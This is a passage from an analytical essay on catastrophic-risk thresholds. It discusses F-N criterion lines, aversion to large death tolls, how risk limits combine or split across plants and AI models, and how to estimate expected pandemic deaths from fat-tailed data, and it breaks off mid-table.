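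That argument doesn't lead to a power law either. Suppose a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. Extinction would then mean the loss of about 126 times as many lives as the eight billion immediate deaths. An exponent of 1.21 gives about the same multiple at eight billion, but it also gives each death 50 times the weight in a disaster that kills 100 million, and four times the weight in one that kills 1,000. Neither disaster would end the human race, so the loss of future generations can't be the reason for those weights.

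### Equal lives and fair risks

The case for using expected deaths rests on counting every death equally, and the most common formal theories of welfare do the same. Rheinberger and Treich, drawing on work by Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), show that it makes no difference whether deaths happen at once under utilitarianism or under two common versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. A theory can count simultaneous deaths as worse only if it lets the value of helping one person depend on how other people are doing, including people the policy doesn't affect. Many theorists find this dependence hard to accept.

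Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that scale aversion also conflicts with sharing risk fairly. Fairness matters because a small group often bears the risk of a project such as a power plant while other people enjoy the benefits, as he notes in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*.

Imagine two villages, North and South, with 100 people each, and a danger that will kill 100 people on average. An official can choose how to divide the danger between the villages.

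| Arrangement | Risk in North and South | Possible death tolls | Expected disutility, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North is doomed | 100% and 0% | 100 for certain | 10,000 |
| One coin picks which village dies | 50% each | 100 for certain | 10,000 |
| Each village tosses its own coin | 50% each | 0 (25%), 100 (50%), 200 (25%) | 15,000 |
| Both villages share one coin | 50% each | 0 (50%), 200 (50%) | 20,000 |

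An official who thinks it unfair to doom North might instead toss a separate coin for each village. That equalises the risk, but it creates a 1 in 4 chance of 200 deaths, which couldn't happen before. If b is 2, that chance is bad enough that the official would prefer to doom North.

The same thing happens with smaller risks. If two groups face independent dangers, the chance that both die is the product of their chances. If the sum of those chances is fixed, the product is largest when they are equal. Keeney showed that anyone who ranks risks only by the number of deaths, and always prefers to share risk equally, must therefore prefer a gamble on the death toll to a certain toll with the same average, which means b is below 1 in the formula N^b.

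Using one coin to pick the village avoids the conflict, since both villages face the same risk and exactly 100 people die. Rheinberger and Treich accordingly list independence as an important limitation of the theorem. But an official who looks only at death tolls can't tell this arrangement from dooming North. Regulators can get around that problem by adding a separate limit on individual risk, as Britain and the Netherlands do, so Keeney's result is mostly a problem for people who want a single formula to cover both death tolls and individual risk.

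### What the public prefers

Regulators often say that scale aversion reflects what the public wants. In 1994 British Rail acted on a version of this idea. For risks that were already high, or that affected many people who had little control over them, it valued preventing a death at £2 million, 2.8 times the figure for roads, according to *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013). Experts set the multiplier by judgement, and the possibility of a catastrophe was one of the factors they considered.

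London Underground commissioned research after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, and *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reports the results. In early 1994, researchers asked 222 Underground users, in 30 discussion groups, whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, and 67% disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich report that the 67% thought separate accidents were worse, but some of them may have thought the two equally bad. The researchers then offered a choice between two safety schemes that would prevent the same number of deaths. The scheme for small accidents was chosen by 46% and the one for large accidents by 23%, while 31% had no preference.

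The researchers used the number of deaths that people would trade between the schemes to calculate that a death in a large accident counted 0.98 times as much as one in a small accident. They later revised this to 0.79 because averaging ratios is misleading. If half a group thinks A is twice as important as B and the other half thinks the reverse, the average ratio is 1.25 in favour of whichever the analyst puts first.

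Some participants doubted that money could do much to prevent large accidents, since the causes are unique and hard to predict, so their answers didn't reflect only how they valued lives. This makes the study weaker evidence that people are neutral about scale, although it still suggests that they weren't demanding a premium for preventing deaths in large accidents.

Later studies of rail safety gave similar results. In 1998, 20% of a sample of 130 people thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. The next year a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. In a follow-up with 150 people from the commuter area, the share rose only to 23%. The rail industry dropped its higher value in 2003.

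The largest of these studies did find some aversion. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, surveyed 1,033 people in person and 1,957 online. Respondents valued preventing a death in a large collision caused by a signal failure 1.18 times as much as preventing one in a single-fatality train accident. For a death in a large tunnel fire, the ratio was 1.11.

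Each ratio implies a value for the exponent b, since the weight per death is N^(b−1). If the large accident kills ten people, a ratio of 1.18 gives a b of about 1.07, and the Underground ratio of 0.79 gives about 0.9. Both are below 1.2, the lowest exponent that SATW reports. A b of 2 would require a ratio of ten.

HSE also commissioned research on whether people would pay more to avoid deaths they dread. In one study in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), 78 people chose between small increases in the risk of dying from two unnamed causes, knowing only how likely each was. They then made similar choices with the causes named, so the researchers could separate dread from the size of the risk. People clearly dreaded murder, drowning, train accidents and fires in public places. But the low risk of dying in a train accident or a public fire roughly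 cancelled out the dread, and the researchers recommended the same value per death for all the causes they studied.

That study was about personal safety. In the same report, Michael Spackman argues that the scale of accidents may matter more to people when they think as citizens than when they think about their own risk. He may well be right, and people should decide on a risk threshold as citizens. Another team asked people to judge, as citizens, which deaths society should prevent first. Their answers depended mainly on the victim's age, who was to blame, and how long the victim suffered. But that study varied the total number of deaths prevented, so it didn't test whether deaths are worse when they happen together.

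Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 survey results covering many kinds of hazard. Thirteen suggested that people prefer the more catastrophic option when the expected deaths are the same, three suggested that people prefer the less catastrophic option, and three were mixed. One of the results favoring the less catastrophic option came from 22 senior French officials, and another came from a survey about nuclear accidents that might kill thousands.

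The third was a direct reply to Keeney. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether it is better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain, or to expose all 100 to independent 1 in 100 risks of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. In a later study, 42 of 53 people chose the gamble instead. In any case, the gamble had only about a 26% chance of killing more than one person, and then usually two or three, so the question has little to do with catastrophes.

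Wording can also reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatened 600 people. Under one programme 400 people would certainly die, and under the other there was a 2 in 3 chance that all 600 would die. 78% of people chose the gamble when the descriptions mentioned deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when they mentioned lives saved.

The surveys are good evidence that the public does not demand a slope of 2, but weaker evidence that neutrality is correct. Psychologists have found that people become numb to large numbers and barely notice the difference between 10,000 and 20,000 deaths. If numbness explains why people accept concentrated deaths, a regulator has little reason to adopt their attitude.

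### The Dutch count plants and floods differently

Government policy is also inconsistent, since the Dutch industrial line had a slope of 2 while the cost-benefit analyses for floods valued every death equally. In Jongejan's illustration, if one death counts as €1 million, 100 deaths count as €100 million under the flood analyses but €10 billion if the death toll is squared, as the industrial line implies. For a flood that kills 1,000 people, the value rises from €1 billion to €1 trillion, which is about what the Dutch economy produces in a year.

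Floods may cost more to prevent than factory accidents, which would be a reason to tolerate floods more often at every death toll. But the difference in cost wouldn't justify a different exponent if the exponent is supposed to measure how bad it is for people to die together.

Jongejan considers two ways to remove the inconsistency. The government could square flood deaths, but loss of life could then dominate its decisions about dikes. It could instead drop the industrial line and count expected deaths, but these are typically negligible for rare accidents, and he doubts that they reflect the anxiety large accidents cause. The flood standards proposed in 2014 moved some way towards the first option, since the approach behind them includes a societal limit with a slope of 2.

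### Counting the indirect harm directly

Michael Faber and other engineers have argued that apparent scale aversion comes from leaving indirect harm out of the damage model. On their view, analysts should estimate the harm from closed factories, overloaded hospitals and lost public trust, add it to the deaths, and leave b at 1. Keeney's *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980) had proposed something similar. It models the direct personal impact of deaths and their indirect effect on society separately, then combines the two.

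We can check an exponent by calculating the indirect harm it implies. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used, 1,000 deaths come to $8.75 billion. A b of 1.2 implies $26 billion of indirect harm on top of that. An economist could compare that figure with the costs of real disasters, and it may be about right for some accidents. A b of 2 implies $8.7 trillion of indirect harm, which is more than the yearly output of any country except the United States and China, and hardly any industrial accident could do that much damage.

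The other evidence mostly fits this view. Rail passengers showed little aversion to large death tolls in a single accident as such, and Three Mile Island did great indirect harm without any immediate deaths. An analyst should be able to predict such effects better by studying the particular hazard than by using an exponent that depends only on N.

A damage model can omit something important without anyone noticing. Spackman thinks cost-benefit analysis can never capture every important consideration, and it isn't clear how an analyst should price the disappearance of a village. A small exponent might be a reasonable stopgap for such losses, provided the analyst doesn't also include them in the damages.

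### From 1,000 deaths to 100 million

Most of this debate has been about train crashes and chemical plants, and some of the arguments don't apply to a pandemic that kills 100 million people.

Keeney's conflict between equalizing risks and avoiding catastrophe nearly disappears in a pandemic. A pandemic exposes almost everyone, and whether one country suffers depends heavily on whether others do. Because countries' risks are already linked, making them more equal does little to raise the chance of a catastrophe.

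The surveys also become much less useful, because most of them asked about fewer than 1,000 deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain loss of 200 people. He thought the first problem deserved priority, but worried that it might get the lowest priority in practice. In his view, losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people because of the damage to society, which a survey about the Underground can't measure.

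An accident that kills 1,000 people may matter mainly as a warning about other plants. If an accident killed 100 million, the deaths themselves would be a much larger part of the harm. But separate accidents, unlike a single enormous one, also give people a chance to fix a problem before it causes more deaths.

The argument from lost institutions gets stronger, though it is uncertain by how much. A hundred million deaths is about one person in 80 worldwide. If those deaths were spread evenly across the world over several years, most institutions might keep working, whereas the same number in one country within a month could destroy that country. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions when the world had fewer than two billion people, and most governments and economies kept functioning.

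Even a small chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction could matter more than the deaths it causes directly. Suppose a pandemic that killed 100 million people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a collapse that ended in extinction, and that a trillion future lives were at stake. The expected loss from the collapse would be about a billion lives, ten times the immediate toll. The probability and the number of future lives are both invented, and nobody can estimate either with confidence, but including them in a damage model at least lets people see and dispute them.

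Someone who values all lives equally can accept that calculation, because the extra weight comes from extra people. With b set to 2, each of the 100 million deaths would instead count as 100 million times worse than a death on its own, even if the pandemic did no further harm.

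## Whether the rules stay consistent when risks are added or divided

Two chemical plants can belong to one company or to two, and their neighbours are in the same danger either way. If both plants pass a rule for tolerable risk when assessed separately, they should therefore pass when assessed together, and likewise if both fail. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines don't meet this standard.

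### Two failures that make a pass

Because an F–N curve has to stay under the criterion line at every death toll, the verdict on a site depends on a single point, the one where its curve is highest relative to the line. Evans and Verlander's intolerability measure, v, is the ratio of curve to line at that point:

v = max over n of F(n)/C(n)

Here F(n) is the curve and C(n) is the line. A site passes if v is 1 or less. A regulator who used v to choose between designs would pick the one whose worst point is least bad, which decision theorists call a *minimax* rule.

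Evans and Høj (2023) set out the proof in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, using two systems and the line F = 1/N. Someone who tolerates 1/N from each system should tolerate 2/N from the pair.

| System | Accidents | v | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per year, 10 deaths each | 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 per year, 100 deaths each | 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1 | 1 |
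| Both, against 2/N | 0.11 per year with 10 or more deaths | 0.11 ÷ 0.2 = 0.55 | 2 |

Each system is only just tolerable, so the pair should be only just tolerable too, with a v of 1. The pair's v is instead 0.55, because the two systems touch the line at different death tolls and each is below the line where the other touches it.

Both systems passed individually here, but the same effect can let two failing systems pass as a pair. If accidents in both become 1.5 times as frequent, each system scores 1.5 and fails, while the pair scores 0.825 and passes. Two companies with one intolerable plant each could therefore merge and own a tolerable pair without making either plant safer.

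A limit on expected deaths doesn't have this problem. Each of the two systems would cause 1.5 expected deaths, which is over its limit of 1, and together they would cause 3, which is over their combined limit of 2. A limit on a single exceedance probability is also consistent, at least if the accidents happen separately. If each plant's chance of killing 50 or more people is twice its limit, the pair's chance is twice their combined limit.

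The inconsistency comes from checking several things and judging by the worst result. A regulator who sets separate limits for 100,000, a million and ten million deaths will have the same problem as one who draws an F–N line. So will a regulator who applies the strictest of several measures, because one plant can fail on expected deaths and the other on exceedance probability, while the pair passes on both.

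For AI, whether the rule stays consistent depends largely on which risks the regulator combines. If two models make the same kind of pandemic more likely, their curves have the same shape, so both are highest relative to the line at the same death toll. Two models that each score 1 then score 1 together, as they should. The problem returns if one model's main danger is frequent, smaller cyberattacks and the other's is a pandemic.

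Evans and Verlander also object that judging a curve by its worst point ignores the rest of it. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a site whose curve follows the British line up to 1,000 deaths has 7.5 times the expected deaths of a site that just meets the line with a single kind of accident. Evans and Verlander would drop the line and have regulators minimise expected disutility.

### Limits and rankings

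Jongejan shows why it is hard to derive a criterion line from expected disutility. Suppose a site has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing ten people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100, and a decision maker considers this barely tolerable. A line based on that judgement allows up to 0.0101 accidents per year with ten or more deaths.

Now suppose the operator makes the larger accident impossible. If harm grows with the square of the death toll, the decision maker should accept the smaller accident 0.02 times per year, because the expected harm would be the same as before. The line still allows only 0.0101 per year, which would keep the expected harm the same only if killing 100 people were no worse than killing ten.

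A broader objection is that using risk limits at all may violate the independence axiom, an assumption of expected utility theory, as Abrahamsen and Aven (2008) show in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*. The axiom is that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C.

An invented case shows how a limit can break the axiom. Option A is to release a weak AI model with no risk, option B is to release a far more useful one with a 0.15% chance per year of a mass-casualty event, and option C is to release nothing. A regulator with a limit of 0.1% per year has to choose A over B. But if a coin toss will decide between the chosen release and C, the risk from choosing B falls to 0.075%, which is within the limit, so the regulator can choose B for its benefits.

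A limit on expected deaths would cause the same reversal, so the axiom gives no reason to prefer that measure. Abrahamsen and Aven find that risk limits may also violate the corresponding axiom of rank-dependent utility theory, even though that theory allows extra weight on the worst outcomes.

Defenders of criterion lines can reply that a limit isn't supposed to rank every option. Nobody derives speed limits from a complete ranking of car journeys, for example. Bedford (2013) argues in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction* that a criterion line defines where an F–N curve may lie, but that a regulator also needs a way to rank curves to compare safety measures. He proposes a separate formula for that ranking.

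Bedford also criticizes the disutility formulas that analysts have used since the 1970s for being insensitive to uncertainty about how often accidents happen. A regulator who relied on one would be indifferent between a hazard with a known chance of 1 in 1,000 per year and one whose chance is equally likely to be 1 in 500 or zero. This uncertainty is large in the case of AI, where forecasters disagree widely about the chance of an outbreak. Bedford's formula has one parameter for aversion to this uncertainty and another for aversion to disasters.

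In *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues reply to Evans and Verlander that criterion lines have proved useful in Dutch industrial policy, whether or not utility theory supports them. It probably helped that an authority could depart from the line when the result seemed odd, as long as it gave reasons.

These replies deal fairly well with the axioms, because a government can have good reasons to rule out some options without ranking the rest, but they don't solve the problem of the merging companies. A line is a poor rule if two plants can fail it separately and pass it together, even when it is used only as a constraint. Its defenders at least have to specify in advance which plants count as one.

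### What counts as one risk

Whether an activity passes can depend on the unit to which the limit applies. The Dutch limit for transporting dangerous goods was 0.01/N² per kilometre of route per year, and Jongejan compares two imaginary routes of 25 kilometres. On the first, every kilometre is exactly at the limit. On the second, one kilometre is at five times the limit and the others have very little risk. The first route passes and the second fails, even though accidents over the whole 25 kilometres are almost five times as frequent on the first.

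Companies can also change the unit being judged. Jongejan notes that moving flights from one airline to another, or splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities, could change whether their risks count as tolerable. Dutch rules used to discourage such splits because the new companies would have counted as each other's neighbours, and the limit on individual risk would almost certainly have forced one of them to close. The government dropped that provision in 2004.

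Anyone setting a limit also has to specify which kinds of harm it covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on fewer kinds of harm should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. The FAA's combined launch limit, for example, is close to the sum of the three limits it replaced.

AI companies mostly set separate capability thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and other dangers. Suppose a company tolerated a 0.03% chance per year of a mass-casualty event from each of three dangers, or 0.09% in total. If it later identified a fourth danger and gave it the same limit, the total would rise to 0.12%, even though no one had decided to tolerate more risk.

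The period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit the yearly business cycle, but developing a biological weapon can take several years. A limit that counted only the harm in a model's first year would miss the harm from a weapon that took longer to develop.

A limit on AI risk could apply to one model, one company, or all the models in the world. A limit per model is the easiest to use, because companies make decisions one model at a time, but it is also the easiest to get around. If the limit were 0.1% per year, a developer whose general model had a risk of 0.3% could instead release four specialised models with a risk of 0.075% each. All four would pass, but the total risk would still be about 0.3%.

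Splitting a risk among several models to stay under a limit works under every measure. A total of 4,000 expected deaths can be divided among four models as easily as a probability can. An additive measure has the advantage that a regulator who suspects a split can add the four numbers back together.

It also isn't always clear what counts as one model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that other companies adapt frontier models and build them into products, and that there is no standard way to list who depends on whom. A limit per company avoids some of these problems, but a company could evade it by moving a risky model into a subsidiary, and the total risk would grow with every new company that entered the market.

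### Dividing a global limit

A limit on all models together would match the danger people face, but no single company could be responsible for meeting it, so governments would have to divide it. The example below divides invented limits equally among ten companies.

| Measure | Global limit | Limit for each company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10,000 per year | 1,000 per year |
| Probability of more than 100,000 deaths | 0.1% per year | 0.01% per year |
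| Criterion line, any slope | C/N^a | (C/10)/N^a |

The first two rows are simple, and companies could even trade their allowances, since each allowance is a single number.

Dividing a criterion line among companies leaves some of the permitted risk unused. In Evans and Verlander's example, a regulator who splits the line of 2/N equally allows 0.1 accidents per year in the first system and 0.01 in the second. The combined line would allow 0.18 and 0.02. To permit these higher frequencies, the regulator would have to give each company a line of a different shape, which would require knowing every company's F–N curve.

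Equal shares may not be sensible, whichever measure is used. Jongejan thinks a national limit should ideally be divided according to what it costs each site to reduce its risk. Because those costs are hard to determine, he suggests using the quantity of dangerous material as a rough substitute. In his example, a road carries 36% of the country's dangerous goods, weighted by how hazardous each substance is, so it gets 36% of the national limit.

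The nearest equivalents for AI might be a model's number of users or the computing power used to train it, but neither is a good guide to danger. A poorly protected model with a few thousand users could easily be more dangerous than a well-protected one with a billion.

Adding the shares back together can also give the wrong result if disasters coincide. Jonkman and colleagues estimated a national F–N curve for Dutch floods by adding the curves of the dike rings, which assumes that only one ring floods at a time. But in the 1953 flood, the dikes broke in about 140 places, across roughly ten of today's rings.

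Suppose two dike rings each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a flood that kills 500 people. If they always flood separately, the country has a 2 in 10,000 chance per year of a flood that kills 500 people. If they always flood together, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one that kills 1,000. Expected deaths are 0.1 per year in both cases, but under an F–N line with a slope of 2, the second case is twice as bad.

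Several companies' AI models could fail together, for instance if the same trick for getting past safeguards worked on all of them. If two companies' models each enabled an attack that killed 60,000 people, and both attacks were part of the same campaign, the event would cause 120,000 deaths. It would reach a threshold of 100,000 deaths, although neither company's share would. Exceedance probabilities can therefore be added only for separate events, whereas expected deaths can be added even when events coincide.

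### Which baseline to use

The expected deaths from two models can't simply be added when both models contribute to the same attack. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps, and a group without AI has a 1% chance of completing each. One company's model raises the chance of completing the first step to 10%, and another company's model does the same for the second.

| Models available | Chance that the attack succeeds | Increase over no AI |
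|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01% | – |
| First only | 0.1% | 0.09 percentage points |
| Second only | 0.1% | 0.09 percentage points |
| Both | 1% | 0.99 percentage points |

If each company tests its model as though the other didn't exist, the two increases add up to 0.18 points. The real increase is 0.99 points, or 5.5 times as much. The increase in expected deaths is also 5.5 times as much if every successful attack kills the same number of people.

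The opposite happens when two models offer the same help. The second one released adds almost no risk beyond what the first already added.

A chemical plant's accidents wouldn't happen without the plant, but people can attempt biological attacks with or without AI. For risks like these attacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit *marginal risk*, the increase that AI causes, and to state it in absolute terms rather than as a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

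The difficulty is that developers use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model.

The choice can decide the result. In Righetti's scenario, the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. Suppose that it rose in six equal steps of 0.15 percentage points, one for each new model, and that a regulator allowed an increase of up to 0.2 percentage points. The sixth model could then have any of these results.

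| Baseline | Increase from the sixth model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 0.90 points | Fail |
| The company's previous model | 0.15 points | Pass |
| A competitor's equally capable model | 0 | Pass |

If each model is compared with the company's previous one, all six pass, although together they make an epidemic seven times as likely. The rule allows a small increase each time but doesn't limit the total. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but their principle doesn't allow a new system to add any risk.

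Using competitors' models as the baseline also means that if ten companies release equally capable models, each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own would make no difference to the risk. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies might also count models they expect their competitors to release, in which case each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

A regulator could avoid this by always measuring from a world without AI and dividing the total increase among the companies. A standard method from game theory is the *Shapley value*, which averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. In the two-step attack, a model adds 0.09 points if it comes first and 0.90 if it comes second, so each company would be responsible for 0.495 points, and the two shares add up to the total of 0.99. If two models offer the same help, each company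 would be responsible for half of the increase.

No company could do this calculation alone, because it would need risk estimates for its competitors' models. A regulator would need the companies' cooperation. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know the most about what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attempt an attack.

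## Whether average deaths can be estimated for fat-tailed pandemics

A limit on expected deaths is only useful if someone can estimate expected deaths. If the distribution of deaths has a fat tail, most of the expected deaths may come from epidemics larger than any on record, which would make them hard to estimate. A limit on exceedance probability only requires an estimate of how likely deaths are to exceed one chosen number.

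### How the cap takes over

Suppose every epidemic kills at least s people and the chance that one kills more than x people is (s/x)^α, a power law with tail index α. If an analyst counts any toll above a cap M as M, the average toll is the area under the exceedance curve from zero to M.

1. Up to s the curve has a height of 1, so this part of the area is s.
2. From s to M the area is the integral of (s/x)^α, which is (s^α M^(1−α) − s)/(1−α).
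3. The two parts add up to (s^α M^(1−α) − αs)/(1−α). If α is exactly 1, the sum is s(1 + ln(M/s)) instead.

If α is above 1, M^(1−α) shrinks as the cap M rises, and the average approaches αs/(α−1). If α is below 1, M^(1−α) grows without limit, and the average depends mainly on M. In the table, s is 10,000 deaths.

| Tail index | Average with a cap of 100 million | Average with a cap of 8 billion |
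|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.5 | 29,800 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 102,000 | 146,000 |
| 0.71 | 474,000 | 1.75 million |
| 0.5 | 2 million | 17.9 million |

The variance depends on the square of the death toll. The average square grows roughly as M^(2−α), so without a cap the variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. A hazard with an index of 1.5 therefore has a finite average but an infinite variance, and the average of past death tolls approaches the true average very slowly.

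In the 0.71 row with a cap of 8 billion, the standard deviation is about 80 million deaths, 46 times the average. An analyst who averaged past death tolls would need about 200,000 epidemics to bring the standard error down to 10% of the true average. Estimating the share of epidemics that kill more than a million people, which is 3.8%, with the same relative precision would take about 2,500 epidemics.

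Epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are one in 690, but they account for 81% of the average deaths per epidemic. A record of 200 epidemics would have a 75% chance of including none of them, in which case its average would be far too low.

### Epidemics since 1600

The index of 0.71 comes from data that Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They recorded 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and new treatments changed how later epidemics ended. They calculated each epidemic's intensity as the number of deaths per thousand people in the world per year.

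The distribution of epidemic intensities has a power-law tail. The researchers assumed that its shape has stayed the same for four centuries while the number of epidemics per year has varied, so they took the shape from the long record and the current rate from 2000 to 2019. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs about once every 880 years, and one as intense as Covid-19 about once every 129 years.

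Those are corrected figures. Marani and colleagues originally gave 400 years and 59 years, and the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) two years later. The correction didn't change the tail index. The error overstated the frequency of epidemics of every size by a factor of 2.2, which affects expected deaths and exceedance probabilities equally, so it gives no reason to prefer either measure.

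Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, needed an estimate of average pandemic deaths to work out how much the world should spend on vaccine factories, so they had to decide how far the tail extends. They capped it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, based on the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, and then tried other caps.

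Their results are in dollars. Dividing by their value of $1.3 million per life and removing an adjustment for future economic growth converts the results to deaths. The last column below gives their formula's result for one million deaths.

| Largest epidemic allowed | Expected deaths per year | Yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people in a year |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 million deaths per year | 156,000 | 1.8% |
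| About 140 million (their main case) | 240,000 | 1.8% |
| About 280 million | 295,000 | 1.8% |
| No cap short of human extinction | 592,000 | 1.8% |

Expected deaths differ almost fourfold between the first row and the last, and no historical record can show which row is right. Glennerster and colleagues say that the power law must break down somewhere before extinction but that it is hard to know where. They chose a low cap to be conservative, which is sensible when arguing for more spending because the case holds even if the losses are larger. In a safety limit, the same choice would be lenient because it could understate expected deaths.

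### Is the average infinite?

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, looked further back, at 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median 76,000. The Black Death alone accounts for 39% of the deaths. In their data, the largest event's share of the total doesn't shrink towards zero as the record grows, as it should if the true average were finite.

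They estimate a tail index of about 0.62, which would make the average infinite. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error allows values from about 0.4 to 1.7, and they concede in a footnote that more data might make the average finite. The index stayed below 1, so the average stayed infinite, when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% and when they dropped up to seven epidemics. But their own table gives a range of 17 million to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza, so a 20% error is a mild test.

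Cirillo and Taleb cap the death toll at the world population, which was 7.7 billion in 2020. They rescale deaths so that this cap maps to infinity, fit an unbounded power law to the rescaled data, and convert the result back. They estimate an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, and 7 million for all epidemics.

Both numbers look too low for the paper's own fit. The 20.1 million follows from the paper's formula with a scale parameter that describes all 72 epidemics. The scale parameter fitted to epidemics above 200,000 deaths gives an average of about 57 million for those epidemics, and therefore about 20 million for all epidemics. Few readers would notice a threefold error in an average like this, because they have nothing obvious to check it against.

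The paper's main critic, Corral (2020), doubts that the deaths follow a power law. *Scientific comment on “Tail risk of contagious diseases”* fits the same data with a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, whose average is always finite. The log-normal fits well, and simulated log-normal data reproduce the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite average. A power law fits about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics. The power law's index also depends on where the analyst starts the tail. It is 0.34 if the tail starts at 33,000 deaths, and larger if the tail starts higher. For epidemics above 33,000 deaths, with the same cap, the average is 167 million deaths if the index is 0.34 and 9.5 million if it is 0.62.

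Corral is right that 72 epidemics can't prove that the average death toll is infinite, but a finite average may still be large or impossible to estimate. His log-normal curve has a finite average of about 25 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from death tolls larger than the world population. Capping the tolls at 7.7 billion lowers the average to 14 million.

| Description of the 72 epidemics | Average deaths | At least 1 million | At least 100 million | At least 1 billion |
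|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 4.9 million | 25% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Power law, bounded | 7 million (published), 20 million (recalculated) | 22% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Log-normal, capped | 14 million | 21% | 1.6% | 0.25% |

The two curves give almost the same chance of more than a million deaths, and even of more than 100 million. They diverge only beyond the largest event in the data.

The average depends even more on whether past tolls are scaled up to today's population. Cirillo and Taleb also list the scaled tolls, which put the Black Death at 2.7 billion deaths. The scaled tolls average about 85 million, 17 times the unscaled average, and two medieval plagues account for four-fifths of the total. The share of epidemics with at least a million deaths rises much less, from 25% to 44%. Neither way of counting is obviously wrong, because a disease doesn't spread in proportion to world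 population, but a larger population has more people who can catch it.

Taleb (2020) concludes that risk management should deal with the tail and the extremes rather than averages. Cirillo and Taleb give the example of the Netherlands, where engineers design dikes for the highest sea levels they expect rather than the average level. Navaie cites their paper to support a similar argument about AI.

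### Influenza alone

In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) made the influential estimate that influenza pandemics cause an expected 720,000 deaths per year. They fitted an exceedance curve to historical pandemics and insurance-industry models, and the parameters they report imply a tail index of 4/3. With that index, the average is finite without a cap, but the variance is infinite.

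In an earlier version, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), Fan, Jamison and Summers attributed about 95% of the expected cost to severe pandemics, those that would kill more than 7 million people. The 1918 pandemic is the only one they classify as severe, so the average depends largely on their estimates of how deadly it was and how often such a pandemic recurs.

Their curve is much too high at a million deaths, where it implies an 11% chance per year of a pandemic at least that deadly. They count only six moderate pandemics since the 1700s, each equivalent to 2 to 6 million deaths today, and adding 1918 gives a rate of about 2% per year. Cirillo and Taleb's table lists five epidemics of any disease that began after 1900 and killed at least a million people. Adding Covid-19 makes six, or about 5% per year. So an exceedance estimate can be badly wrong too, but at this death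 toll anyone can find the error by counting past pandemics.

### The severity estimate in the AI model

Righetti took the average death toll in his model of AI-assisted bioterrorism mostly from this literature. The studies of past epidemics give yearly deaths, so to estimate deaths per event he assumed that an epidemic lasts two years. Fan and colleagues' work implies an average of about 20 million deaths per event. The other sources and a survey of forecasters gave averages of 1 million to 4.5 million.

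When he left out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Epidemics that large, which forecasters have practically no experience of, therefore account for more than half of the average in most of his sources. He settled on an estimate of 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million.

The 2.5 million does seem to be an average, because a log-normal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. But his headline figure of 14,000 deaths per year with AI is a median, so it is lower than the 26,000 given by multiplying 2.5 million by his 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic.

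Even 26,000 is too low, because the 1.05% chance used to calculate it is also a median, from a range of 0.15% to 12.75%. If the simulated values are roughly log-normal, the average chance is about 2.6%, which gives 65,000 deaths per year. Applying the same assumption directly to his range for deaths, 1,200 to 305,000, gives 58,000.

| | Righetti's median | Approximate average |
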